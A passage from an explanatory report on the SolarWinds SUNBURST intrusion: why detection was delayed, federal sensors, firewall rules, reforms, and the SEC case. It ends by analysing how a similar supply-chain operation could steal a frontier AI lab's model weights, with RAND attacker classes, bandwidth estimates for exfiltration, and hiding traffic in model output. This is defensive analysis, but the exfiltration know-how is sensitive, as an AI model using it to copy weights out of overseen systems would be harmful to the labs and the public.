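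This was a reasonable decision for a company with one client and one suspicious server. Its job was to get the attackers out, and it did. It is also risky for a security company to accuse a large software maker of shipping malware if it can't say where the malware is. But SolarWinds had recently heard about another suspicious Orion server, and a second report might have made both harder to dismiss.

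### Odd traffic at the Justice Department

The other server, which ran a trial version of Orion, belonged to the Justice Department. In late May 2020, the department noticed unusual traffic from the server to an unfamiliar system on the internet. The public did not learn of this until April 2023, when Kim Zetter reported it in WIRED. The security expert Bruce Schneier quotes her article in *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier*.

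The department asked Mandiant, then FireEye's investigations business, to help find out whether someone had hacked the server, and also brought in Microsoft. According to Zetter's report, as quoted by ReversingLabs, investigators suspected that the attackers had broken into the server directly, perhaps through a flaw in Orion. SolarWinds' engineers looked for one but found none. The department told CISA about the breach at the time. In August the department bought Orion, which ReversingLabs reads as a sign that it thought the danger had passed.

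The investigators were right to suspect Orion, but they were looking for the wrong thing. Engineers usually look for flaws in the stored source code, which never contained SUNBURST.

This case also complicates the most popular explanation for the delay, that nobody shared information. The Justice Department told the responsible government agency, the software's maker and two of the companies best placed to understand the problem. They had the clue but did not realize that SolarWinds itself was delivering the malware. Brad Smith of Microsoft told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the clues were scattered across companies and agencies, and Mandia wanted investigators to be required to report them in confidence to a central agency. Such an agency might have helped by comparing this case with Volexity's, but someone would still have had to reverse-engineer the program.

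The attackers were also active elsewhere in the department, which later estimated that they gained access to prosecutors' email on 7 May. If that date is right, they had been able to read the email for more than two weeks when staff noticed the odd traffic. No public evidence shows whether they reached the email through the trial server, or whether investigators looked beyond that server at the time.

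### Palo Alto Networks and the questions to SolarWinds

When Palo Alto Networks blocked Cobalt Strike on its Orion server that autumn, the attempt did not look like a new kind of attack, because many hackers use the tool. The company raised it with SolarWinds. According to WHYY, Ramakrishna told NPR that security staff from both companies worked on it together but could not identify a supply-chain attack, and that SolarWinds closed the ticket.

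The SEC's complaint gives a less flattering account. It describes enquiries to SolarWinds from an unnamed government agency and an unnamed security company, whose circumstances closely match those of the Justice Department and Palo Alto. It alleges that a SolarWinds employee recognised the similarity between the two attacks, but told the security company, when it asked, that SolarWinds had not seen anything like this before. He then allegedly admitted to a colleague that he had lied. The SEC dropped the case without proving this in court.

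If the allegation is true, SolarWinds had the most useful combination of clues of anyone outside Russia. Two hacked Orion servers in unrelated organisations, with similar traffic, suggest a problem with Orion rather than with either customer. But SolarWinds had so many customers that some would have suffered ordinary break-ins in any given month, so two similar cases may not have seemed remarkable to a small security team.

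In November 2020, a month before the intrusion was discovered, a senior security manager at SolarWinds wrote to a colleague that "we're so far from being a security minded company".

### How FireEye found the backdoor

FireEye found the backdoor by following up a routine alert about an employee's phone. The company's staff logged in with a password and a code sent to their phone. In late November 2020, an alert showed that a second phone had been registered to receive one employee's codes. Mandia told two House committees in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia* (2021) that such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out. According to CBS News, a member of FireEye's security staff still called the employee, who had not registered the phone.

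The alert came from a phone registration, not from Orion or SUNBURST. The attackers were already inside and using stolen logins. Registering a phone was one of the few things they did that created a record the phone's supposed owner could immediately deny.

FireEye put about 100 people on the investigation. They compared the traces with the company's records of 17 years of earlier break-ins, and nothing matched. Mandia told the Senate Intelligence Committee that he also asked Microsoft and US intelligence agencies about the attackers' IP addresses, and that none of them had seen those addresses before. FireEye still did not know how the attackers had got in when it announced the theft of its security-testing tools on 8 December. With the announcement, it published more than 500 countermeasures to help others detect or block the stolen tools.

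By then the investigators had followed almost every other lead. The earliest sign of the attackers was on a server running Orion, so the investigators decompiled Orion, turning the finished program back into code that a specialist can read. The update, which Mandia called "the last place you'd look for an intrusion", contained 18,000 files, 3,500 of them executable. Decompiling it produced more than a million lines of assembly code, the basic instructions that a processor carries out, and the analysts found SUNBURST among them.

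FireEye told SolarWinds about the intrusion on 12 December, and the next day FireEye published the domain names and file details that other organisations needed to search their own networks.

Mandia told CBS News that "if we didn't do investigations for a living, we wouldn't have found this". He has an interest in saying so, because his company sells investigations, but the scale of this one supports him. Very few of Orion's customers could have spared 100 specialists for several weeks, or would have had records good enough to trace the earliest activity to one server. Skill was not enough, though, since Mandiant had reportedly helped the Justice Department in the summer without finding the backdoor. The most likely difference is that Mandiant put more effort into the November investigation, because someone had stolen from FireEye itself, than into a problem that in May involved a single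 trial server at a client.

Senators asked whether the spying would have continued if FireEye had missed the phone. Mandia believed someone would have found the backdoor eventually. When he told government officials about it, he said, "nobody was surprised", because people had already sensed something was wrong on certain networks. The think tank, Justice and Palo Alto cases support his view, since all three had led investigators to an Orion server. But as far as the public record shows, none was still under active investigation by late November.

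The public disclosure also depended on FireEye's choice, since its lawyers had advised that no law required it to announce the break-in when it did. Microsoft concluded that it had no legal duty to disclose either. Its contracts with federal agencies prohibited it from telling one agency that hackers had attacked another, so it had to ask each victim to pass the news on. Smith called this frustrating but said that agencies typically did so within a day, so the rule explains little of the months-long delay.

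Mandia told the House committees that most victims had no idea of the break-in until the police or a business partner contacted them. Smith recalled that some customers assumed Microsoft's warning call was a scam and hung up.

### Why the federal sensors saw nothing

The US government had its own warning system, called EINSTEIN. CISA runs its sensors at the points where civilian agencies' networks meet the internet. In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden on 3 June, CISA (2021) described three parts:

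- EINSTEIN 1 records the flow of traffic in and out of an agency's network.
- EINSTEIN 2 looks for signs of intrusion in that traffic.
- EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated tries to block malicious traffic before it does harm.

To detect and block intrusions, EINSTEIN relied mainly on indicators such as domain names and IP addresses that attackers had used before. CISA collected these from public, commercial and classified sources. This works against attackers who reuse domains and addresses, but the SVR used new ones that were on nobody's list, so EINSTEIN had no indicators to match them against.

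Every active backdoor looked up names under avsvmcloud.com, so that one indicator would have been enough to find most of them. Once CISA had indicators from FireEye and others, it searched EINSTEIN 1's records and identified agencies that the attackers might have compromised. The sensors had therefore recorded at least some of the relevant traffic, but nobody had known which part mattered.

CISA also had a tool at two internet providers that used machine learning to look for suspicious traffic without a list of known threats. It missed SUNBURST too, and CISA pointed out that similar commercial products had also failed. SUNBURST disguised its traffic as ordinary Orion traffic, which hid it from people and probably from these tools as well.

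In the same letter, CISA wrote that it knew of no agency or company with technology for spotting abnormal network behaviour that would have detected the intrusion. This is hard to reconcile with Zetter's report, because the Justice Department had noticed abnormal traffic from an Orion server a year earlier and, according to her sources, had told CISA. The statement could still be true if a person rather than a product noticed the traffic, or if CISA did not count an alert as a detection when nobody understood it. But it gave Wyden the impression that no one in government had seen anything, when at least one department had.

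Senators also raised a legal gap. The National Security Agency (NSA) has the government's best tools for watching foreign hackers but is not allowed to monitor domestic networks, and the attackers ran much of the operation from servers inside the United States. Smith called the choice of American servers "sort of an I.Q. test", which the attackers had passed. George Kurtz of CrowdStrike thought they simply wanted to blend in. Even with permission to monitor domestic networks, the NSA would have needed some way to pick out this traffic from everything else in a commercial data centre, and the intelligence agencies did not recognise the attackers' addresses when FireEye asked about them.

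### What missing logs cost

Short or missing logs made the late discovery more damaging, because by December many agencies had probably lost their records of how the spying began. Agencies told GAO that uneven data preservation had limited the evidence they could collect, according to HSToday's *GAO Reviews Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents*. They also said sharing information with one another was slow and difficult.

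Short log retention does less to explain the chances missed in the summer. When the Justice Department and Volexity were investigating, the attackers' activity was only days or weeks old, so even logs kept for a short time could have covered it. But an agency that kept no logs had no record in which to notice it. Wales told senators that cloud security standards varied with each agency's contract and supplier, and that a common minimum for keeping logs might be necessary.

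### Would a firewall rule have stopped it?

Wyden argued that the government could have stopped SUNBURST with a basic firewall precaution, without better sensors. A firewall controls which connections may pass between a network and the internet. Many organisations use one mainly to stop outsiders from connecting in, and let their own machines connect out fairly freely. The NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the government, both recommended blocking traffic in both directions by default and allowing only what the organisation needs.

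Ramakrishna confirmed to the Senate Intelligence Committee that Orion could do its regular monitoring work without an internet connection. Wyden then asked CISA whether blocking Orion servers' outgoing connections would have defeated the malware. CISA agreed that this "would have neutralized the malware" and said it had seen victims whose firewalls blocked the connection attempts and who suffered no further intrusion.

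A firewall rule that blocked only the Orion server's direct connections would have stopped SUNBURST from connecting to a command-and-control server, which the attackers needed to do more than the initial steps. The rule would have let the backdoor's first DNS lookups through, because they went through the organisation's own DNS server. The attackers could therefore still have learned the network's name and ordered the backdoor to prepare for a direct connection.

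The blocked attempts could also have been a warning, because the firewall would have logged an Orion server trying to reach a destination it had no reason to contact.

#### How many agencies did this?

No public count exists. CISA's letter mentions "victim networks" without giving a number or saying whether they belonged to agencies or companies. Newshub's *SolarWinds hackers could have been halted by simple security measure* (2021) refers only to "several targets".

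The IRS is the only agency known to have had equivalent protection. Wyden said at the Senate hearing that it had installed Orion on a server with no internet connection, so the malware could not contact the attackers. The IRS reported no evidence of a breach, unlike its parent department, the Treasury. This suggests the protection helped, but the public does not know how the attackers entered the Treasury, and the attackers may have been less interested in tax records.

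#### The objections

Security executives at the hearing were skeptical of the firewall argument. Mandia said his company ran more than 600 practice attacks a year and that a firewall had never stopped one. He also called strict rules "operationally cumbersome". Smith agreed with him, and Kurtz called firewalls a speed bump. Senator Richard Burr compared relying on them to washing your hands during the pandemic but refusing to wear a mask.

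These are good objections to relying on firewalls alone, but Wyden had asked whether the advice offered "a measure of protection". Skilled attackers can usually find a permitted route out of a large network full of laptops and web browsers, but a single server that hardly needs the internet is much easier to isolate. Mandia also had some reason to play down the advice, since FireEye's own Orion server had evidently been able to reach the attackers.

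A stronger objection is that the rule would have protected customers from SUNBURST but not from the SVR. The security experts quoted by SC Magazine thought outbound blocking alone would not have kept the attackers out, and the SVR had entered many networks without using Orion. If most Orion customers had isolated their servers, the SVR could have designed a backdoor that received its commands through DNS, or chosen a supplier whose product had to be online. Either would have taken extra time. CISA's claim does hold for the backdoor the SVR built.

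CISA had not ordered agencies to follow the NSA and NIST advice. It told Wyden that requiring specific settings across the government would be impractical because agencies' needs differ. It was, however, considering where it could use its powers to require safer configurations. It also had no figures on how many agencies had divided their internal networks into sections, which it had long recommended to make it harder for intruders to move around.

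## What did the government change, and did it work?

The government ordered agencies to disconnect Orion within a day, imposed sanctions on Russia four months later, and in May 2021 began a broad reform of federal cybersecurity. The reforms to agencies' own networks are still in force, but most agencies have not finished implementing them. The rules for software companies, which addressed the SolarWinds method most directly, became optional in January 2026.

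### Disconnecting Orion

CISA issued its emergency order on Sunday, 13 December 2020, and gave agencies until noon the next day to confirm that they had disconnected or switched off the affected versions of Orion. *Mitigate SolarWinds Orion Code Compromise*, which contains the order and its later amendments, called these steps the only known remedy at the time. Agencies with the necessary skills first had to copy the memory of their Orion servers, because switching a server off destroys the evidence in its memory.

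On 6 January 2021, CISA set out when agencies could use Orion again. The NSA had examined a new version and confirmed that the backdoor was gone. If the attackers had done more on an agency's network than receive the backdoor's first signals, the agency had to keep the infected servers disconnected until it consulted CISA. Other agencies could rebuild Orion after a forensic check.

CISA warned that even the clean version carried some risk. The attackers had spent a long time with Orion's code, so they were well placed to find accidental flaws that nobody else knew about. But agencies that gave up Orion lost a tool for monitoring their own networks, and CISA left them to weigh the two risks.

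The order closed the Orion route quickly, but evicting the attackers took agencies months more.

### The sanctions of April 2021

On 15 April 2021, the White House formally blamed the SVR and announced that it was expelling ten staff of Russia's diplomatic mission in Washington, some of them intelligence officers. The Treasury imposed sanctions on six Russian technology companies for supporting the intelligence services' hacking. It also barred US financial institutions from buying new bonds directly from the Russian government. The measures were also a response to Russian election interference. Russia expelled ten American diplomats in return.

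The sanctions did not stop the SVR from hacking American targets. Six weeks after they were imposed, Microsoft reported that the same group was sending malicious emails through an account belonging to the US Agency for International Development. In January 2024 the company disclosed that the group had broken into Microsoft's corporate email, including senior executives' accounts. CISA then warned federal agencies that the hackers had stolen emails between agencies and Microsoft. The sanctions may have made the SVR's work more expensive, but there is no public evidence that they changed what it was willing to do.

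### What Executive Order 14028 required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021. A White House fact sheet issued that day, *President Signs Executive Order Charting New Course to Improve the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), listed SolarWinds as one of three recent incidents behind the order. The others were the hacking of Microsoft Exchange email servers and an attack on the fuel company Colonial Pipeline.

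The order itself, the White House's *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), relied on the government's power as a customer to influence software companies, and gave agencies direct instructions. Its main requirements were:

- Software companies would have to attest, or formally declare, that they followed secure development practices. These included keeping build systems under separate administration, monitoring them, and limiting the outside products used in them.
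- They would also have to provide a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a product. The order compares it to the list of ingredients on food packaging.
- Agencies and their IT suppliers would have to keep logs, protect them against tampering, and give them to CISA and the FBI on request.
- Agencies would have to plan a move to "zero trust". In this approach, a network does not trust a person or machine merely for being inside it. It checks each request for access and allows only what the user needs for the job.

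The order also required agencies to adopt multifactor authentication and encryption within 180 days. It called for new contract terms under which suppliers would report the most serious incidents within three days and share what they knew with other agencies. Those terms would have removed the kind of restriction that had stopped Microsoft from telling one agency about an attack on another.

These measures would have helped to different degrees against the SVR's operation. A separate, closely monitored build system directly addresses threats like SUNSPOT, which ran on SolarWinds' build server for months. But an attestation is only a vendor's promise that it has such a system, and SolarWinds had already made promises on its website that it did not fully keep.

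A software bill of materials (SBOM) would probably not have revealed SUNBURST. The attackers hid the backdoor in one of SolarWinds' own files, so a list of Orion's components would have looked normal. SBOMs are more useful when someone finds a flaw in a widely used component and customers need to know which of their products contain it.

Zero trust would have limited how far the attackers could move from an Orion server, although Orion needed broad access to do its job. It would have helped less against forged SAML tokens, because checking every request still requires a reliable way to identify who sent it.

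### Which requirements survive?

The requirements for software companies did not last long. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, told agencies in September 2022 to collect attestations from them, but CISA did not release the final form until March 2024. Companies filled in the form themselves, and the government had no routine way to check their answers.

Four days before he left office, Biden tried to add a check on suppliers' security attestations. The White House's *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), Executive Order 14144, said that some suppliers committed to good practices but left well-known flaws unfixed. Under its plan, suppliers would have sent CISA evidence for their attestations, and CISA would have checked a sample. The national cyber director would have published the results, naming the companies,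 and could have referred failures to the Attorney General.

President Trump deleted this plan in June 2025 through Executive Order 14306, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (White House, 2025). He kept related work at NIST on secure development and on delivering updates safely, and he did not amend Biden's 2021 order. Still, many in the industry took the deletion as a sign that the administration disliked the attestation form, according to *Software De-Simplified* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

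On 23 January 2026, OMB's director, Vought (2026), withdrew the attestation requirement in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, calling it "unproven and burdensome". According to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026), he also argued that the policy had distracted agencies from setting requirements to suit their own needs and had not addressed insecure hardware.

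Agencies may still ask for the form if their own risk assessment supports it. They also have more discretion over SBOMs (Davis Wright Tremaine, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach*, 2026). CISA still maintains the standard for SBOMs, and in July 2026 it replaced the 2021 guidance on what they should contain (Kristen Smith, *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance*, 2026).

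Vought kept the requirement that agencies maintain a complete inventory of their software and hardware. Such an inventory could have helped the Federal Aviation Administration count its SolarWinds servers faster after the intrusion was discovered.

Vought had a point when he called the process "unproven". No public evidence shows that the attestation form prevented an attack, and a careless company could have signed it as easily as a careful one. Biden acknowledged in his January 2025 order that secure development practices "are not sufficient" against determined states with ample resources. But the Trump administration deleted the plan for checking attestations seven months before it withdrew the requirement to collect them, so attestation with checks was never tried. The form also required a company's management to sign specific claims about its build systems, and lying to the government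 can be a crime. Companies now have to make those claims only if an agency asks for them.

### How far have agencies got?

Federal security was poor before the reforms. In fiscal year 2020, inspectors general rated security programmes effective at only seven of 23 civilian agencies, according to GAO's *Hacks Bring New Urgency to Moves by Congress and Agencies* (2022).

On paper, the government then carried out most of Biden's order. In April 2024, GAO reviewed the order's 55 leadership and oversight requirements, which mostly concerned the central agencies responsible for guidance. Agencies had fully completed 49 and partly completed five, according to Executive Gov, a news site covering federal contracting. GAO considered the remaining one not applicable.

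The order gave priority to "critical software", including programs that need high privileges or direct access to a network. Orion needed both. Three years later, GAO was still recommending that CISA issue its list of the types of software that counted as critical.

Agencies made slower progress, especially on logging. In August 2021 OMB told them to keep most logs for 12 months in searchable form and another 18 months in storage, which would have covered the whole period the SVR used SUNBURST. Agencies had two years to reach the most advanced of OMB's logging levels. GAO found in December 2023 that only three of 23 had done so and 17 were still at the lowest level, which OMB called "not effective".

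An intrusion in 2023 suggests that agencies had lacked detailed logs. Chinese hackers obtained a Microsoft signing key and forged tokens to read email at the State and Commerce Departments, including that of the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The State Department noticed because it paid for a more expensive Microsoft licence that logged access to individual messages, and had set up an alert for unusual activity. Its staff found the intrusion about a month after it began, whereas the SVR had read Justice Department email for more than seven months. State's success may owe more to its own security team than to the executive order, but it shows that good logs can help staff detect even forged tokens.

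The most recent evidence concerns zero trust. GAO's *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance*, published in November 2026, reviewed 22 large civilian agencies. Nearly all had complete plans, but by August 2026 only five had addressed all the federal guidance GAO checked. FedScoop's *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (2026) lists them as the Departments of Labor, Transportation and Veterans Affairs, the Social Security Administration, and the General Services Administration, which handles federal buildings and purchasing. Treasury, Homeland Security, Justice and Energy are not among them.

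GAO also asked whether agencies had recorded how far they had applied zero trust to their most valuable systems. According to FedScoop, 13 had done so fully, six partly and three not at all. Agency officials blamed shortages of staff and money, among other things. GAO made 40 recommendations to the 17 agencies that fell short.

This audit mainly measured planning and documentation, so an agency could do well with weak defences or poorly with strong ones. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, met all the zero-trust guidance, but five months earlier GAO had told it to improve its security monitoring and incident response in the cloud. *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the State Department and the Small Business Administration received similar advice. These gaps are significant because the SVR had read most of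 its victims' email in the cloud.

### The case against SolarWinds

The SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, on 30 October 2023, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security. *So Long, SolarWinds* (2025), a post on a website for corporate lawyers, describes two unusual features of the case: the SEC charged a security chief personally, and it argued that weak cybersecurity broke a law on internal accounting controls, the procedures a company uses to keep its financial records accurate.

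In July 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the case. He rejected the accounting argument because the law it relied on concerns financial controls, not computer security generally. He also dismissed the claims about how SolarWinds described the attack after its discovery. The remaining claims concerned the security statement on SolarWinds' website. Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025) calls them a "narrow slice" of the fraud claims.

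The SEC had indicated that it would take these claims to trial. But on 2 July 2025 the two sides told the court they had agreed in principle to settle, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025). They missed the court's September deadline for completing the settlement. On 20 November the SEC dropped the case "with prejudice", which means it cannot bring the same claims again.

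The SEC announced the dismissal in *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) and gave no reason except that it was exercising "its discretion". *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues, 2025) calls the decision a "U-turn". SolarWinds and Brown agreed not to seek their legal fees. Freshfields' *SEC seeks dismissal of cybersecurity disclosure case against SolarWinds* notes that the agency's new enforcement director, Margaret Ryan, signed the filing herself instead of leaving it to the lawyers who had run the case. This suggests that the decision came from the top, but it doesn't show whether she thought the evidence was weak or simply disliked this kind of case.

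#### What can a software company still be liable for?

A company can still face a fraud case for false public claims about its security, since the judge allowed that part of the SEC's case to continue. But no court decided whether SolarWinds' statement was false, and other judges do not have to follow a single trial court's ruling. The SEC wrote that the dismissal did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

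Securities law protects investors, so it is a poor substitute for a legal duty to customers. The fraud claims against SolarWinds depended on what the company had said about its security, not on the harm the backdoor did to the agencies that installed it. A company with equally weak security that had promised less would have faced less legal risk.

SolarWinds paid $26 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit, but it never paid the SEC a penalty over the attack. In October 2024, however, the SEC fined four of the victims (Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast) a total of about $7 million for playing down how the attack had affected them.

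### Later break-ins at the same departments

Hackers have since used other companies' products to get into two of the departments that the SVR breached. In each case, the US government or the software maker blamed Chinese hackers. Neither intrusion involved an update that hackers had tampered with, so the two cases are only a partial test of the reforms.

| Intrusion | What the attackers used | Did they need to break into the supplier? | What could have limited the damage |
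|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | A backdoor in a signed update | Yes, as far as its build server | Isolating the Orion server |
| Treasury through BeyondTrust, 2024 | A stolen key to a remote-support service | Yes, to get the key | Restricting what the service could reach |
| Nuclear security agency through SharePoint, 2025 | Flaws in a program on the customer's own servers | No | Taking the servers off the internet or moving to the cloud version |

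#### Treasury, 2024

BeyondTrust sells software that lets support staff control an employee's computer remotely. In December 2024 it told the Treasury that hackers had stolen a key protecting the cloud version of this service. The hackers had used the key to get past the service's security, connect to Treasury workstations and read unclassified documents. According to the Washington Post, they reached the office that administers sanctions. China denied responsibility.

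BeyondTrust's service already had access to the Treasury's computers, so the hackers did not need to alter any software or wait for the Treasury to install anything. An attestation about secure development would have had little bearing on this. Zero trust is more relevant, since it would mean limiting what a support tool could reach and checking each session, including those through a trusted supplier.

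The response was faster than in 2020. BeyondTrust detected suspicious activity on 2 December and warned the Treasury six days later. The department classed the breach as a major incident and informed Congress before the end of the month. But the supplier found the intrusion, so the case does not show that the Treasury had become better at detecting intrusions.

#### The nuclear security agency, 2025

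SharePoint is a Microsoft program for storing and sharing documents. In July 2025 hackers began exploiting flaws in the version that customers run on their own servers. Microsoft had released fixes earlier that month, but they were incomplete. The Department of Energy confirmed that the attacks had affected the department, including its National Nuclear Security Administration, from 18 July. Bloomberg reported that the hackers were not known to have taken any sensitive or classified information.

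The flaws were mistakes in Microsoft's code, not something the attackers had planted. The attackers could break into any vulnerable server they could reach over the internet, without first getting into Microsoft. Prompt updating had exposed Orion's customers to the backdoor, but here it helped protect customers once Microsoft released complete fixes. Customers also had to replace their servers' secret keys, because the attackers had stolen keys from some servers and could use them to return even after an update. The SVR's victims had similarly needed to replace their stolen signing keys.

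The Department of Energy said that only "a very small number" of its systems were affected, and credited its wide use of Microsoft's cloud, where the flaws did not exist. It had an interest in playing down the breach, but the explanation is plausible, and Biden's 2021 order had told agencies to speed up their move to the cloud. However, that move makes agencies more dependent on Microsoft's own security. The hackers who forged tokens in 2023 needed only one stolen Microsoft key to read email at two departments.

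## Could the same kind of operation reach a frontier lab's model weights?

An operation like the SVR's could probably get into the network of a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models, because labs also run a lot of software written by other companies. Stealing a model would be harder than stealing emails, because the attackers would have to copy its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The weights fill a very large set of files, and a partial copy is of little use, whereas a single email can be useful to a spy.

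Weights are worth stealing because whoever copies them can run the model without paying to train it and without the developer's restrictions. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

### RAND's attackers and their chances

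RAND's team interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. The experts it thanks include Anne Neuberger, who led the White House response to SolarWinds. The team listed 38 ways an attacker could steal weights or get closer to them, from phishing to a military takeover of a data centre.

RAND's "Securing AI Model Weights" sorted attackers into five classes, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), by the people, time and money behind an operation, and defined five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. For example, a lab at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 attack. RAND is more cautious about the top level, saying only that a lab at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations.

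Three of the 38 routes go through suppliers:

- **Services and equipment** are things the lab uses, such as computers, operating systems, chat programs and monitoring tools.
- **Code** means outside components, many of them open source, that the lab builds into its own programs.
- **Vendors with access** are outside firms that can see the lab's data or systems. Hackers who stole US government personnel records, for instance, got in with a subcontractor's login.

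The experts scored how likely each class of attacker was to succeed by each route, on a scale from 1 (up to a 20% chance) to 5 (more than 80%), with each point covering 20 percentage points.

| Class | Typical operation | Services and equipment | Code | Vendors with access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OC2: professionals after easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
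| OC3: crime groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Orion belongs under services and equipment, where RAND lists SolarWinds as an example. These scores give a standard state operation a more than 80% chance of success by that route, and the best criminal groups a 60–80% chance. RAND believes the top states can run more than 100 such operations a year. The lower scores for vendors probably reflect how few outside firms need access to a lab's weights.

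The scores overstate the danger to a well-defended lab. RAND asked the experts to imagine an average technology company with only basic security, equivalent to SL1. An attack also counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remained. If a theft takes four steps and the attacker has an independent 80% chance at each, the whole theft would succeed about 41% of the time. A state could try again, though, and a second independent attempt would raise its overall chance to about 65%.

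The experts also varied widely in their answers about supply-chain attacks, and for all kinds of attack they agreed less about states than about weaker attackers. RAND describes the scores as a rough centre of opinion, not a true average, so the difference between a 4 and a 5 means little, but the jump between OC2 and OC3 is probably real.

### What would take Orion's place?

Labs have good reason not to publish a list of all the software they run, since it would help attackers. But any company that trains and sells large models needs several kinds of software with access like Orion's.

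| Kind of software | What it can usually do | Compared with Orion |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Read performance data from servers across the network, sometimes with administrator logins | The closest match |
| Endpoint security, which looks for malware on staff computers and servers | Inspect and block files and running programs | Deeper access to each machine, and a constant need for updates |
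| Identity | Decide who can log in to what | Could vouch for an attacker as any employee |
| Build tools | Turn the lab's source code into finished programs | Could plant a backdoor in the lab's own software |
| Cloud management | Create machines, change permissions and copy stored data | Could reach the place where the lab stores its weights |
| Open-source AI libraries | Run inside the programs that train models or answer users | Already in the same program as the weights |

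After getting in through Orion, the SVR still had to work its way to the email. Some of the software in the table is much closer to the weights. RAND was especially worried about AI libraries. It warned that popular ones such as PyTorch and TensorFlow may depend on too many other packages to be reliably secure, and that AI developers often work fast and use unaudited code.

A lab cannot solve this by buying fewer outside products. RAND's lowest security level already includes commercial identity and endpoint security products, because a company with a small security budget that builds its own is more likely to create flaws than fix them. Each purchase adds a supplier that attackers could go through. In a 2022 case that RAND cites, hackers got into Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, through one of its vendors, and then reached 366 companies through Okta.

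Labs that rent computers from a cloud company also depend on that company's security. After Chinese hackers forged Microsoft login tokens in 2023, a federal review board found that Microsoft's "security culture was inadequate", according to ProPublica.

### From a foothold to the weights

The SVR broke into one supplier and then picked its victims from thousands of customers. Attackers who wanted model weights would instead start with a handful of labs and look for a supplier that at least one of them used. This makes choosing a supplier harder, since the most convenient one may be well defended. But the attackers could program the backdoor to stay inactive on every other customer's network, so fewer organisations would have a chance to notice it.

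Once the backdoor was running, it would have to contact its operators. A monitoring server that doesn't need the internet can be as isolated as the IRS's Orion server was. Endpoint security and cloud tools usually have to contact their makers, so a lab can restrict their connections but rarely block them completely.

The SVR next took over victims' login systems because those systems controlled access to email. Thousands of employees have to read email every day from many places, so anyone who can pose as an employee can read it too. By contrast, very few people at a lab need to read the weights. Most staff only need to send the model questions and get answers, which they can do through a program that never gives them the weights. If a lab has set things up this way, an attacker with a researcher's login could use the model but not copy it.

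RAND listed eight urgent measures for protecting model weights, including gathering all copies on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and making it harder to copy the weights from the programs that use them. It found that frontier labs had not yet fully adopted these measures when it wrote its report, although most were feasible within about a year.

Stray copies could undo much of the benefit of keeping weights in few places. Training a model produces intermediate versions, and researchers may make temporary copies and forget to delete them. RAND gave state attackers its top score for finding less secure copies of sensitive data, so a lab has to work to limit where copies exist.

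#### Getting terabytes out

Frontier models take up terabytes, according to RAND, which expected them to grow. The roughly 3,000 Justice Department mailboxes may also have held terabytes in total, but the SVR could search for the messages it wanted and leave the rest. Someone with half of a model's weights normally can't run the model, though RAND treats the value of a partial copy as an open question. A thief can shrink the files by storing each number less precisely, though this makes the model somewhat worse.

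Take a model of two terabytes, which is 16 trillion bits. The time needed to copy it depends on how fast the attackers dare to send data:

- At 1 gigabit per second, a speed that many office connections can reach, it would take about four and a half hours.
- At 10 megabits per second, it would take about 18 days.
- At 1 megabit per second, it would take about 185 days.

SUNBURST could not have copied out the model weights. Its best-disguised replies held up to 10,000 bytes each, so sending two terabytes would have taken at least 200 million of them. The attackers would have had to install a tool for moving large files and hide the traffic some other way.

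Even the slowest of these speeds would have been fast enough for the SVR, which had access to Justice Department email for more than seven months. But labs release new models often, so a thief who takes half a year to copy one may end up with an outdated model. A large, steady flow of data from the machines that hold the weights is also easier for defenders to spot than a few stolen emails, and hardware that limits the flow could slow the theft further.

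Labs cannot keep the weights offline, because they earn money by letting customers use their models over the internet. The servers that run the models need the weights in memory, which puts the weights a short distance from the public network. The models' responses also create a lot of legitimate outgoing traffic, which could help hide an attacker slowly copying the weights out.

Discovering the intrusion would also help a lab less than it helped the agencies. When FireEye exposed SUNBURST, victims could start removing the SVR from their networks and protect their future email. A lab that discovers its weights have already been stolen can protect its next model, but it cannot get the stolen one back.

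#### What a SolarWinds-style operation would suit better

The same methods would work better against a lab's research ideas than against its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to these "insights", the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. Unlike weights, they cannot be kept on a few secure servers, because they are in code, documents, staff messages and people's heads, and some are short enough to explain in a conversation.

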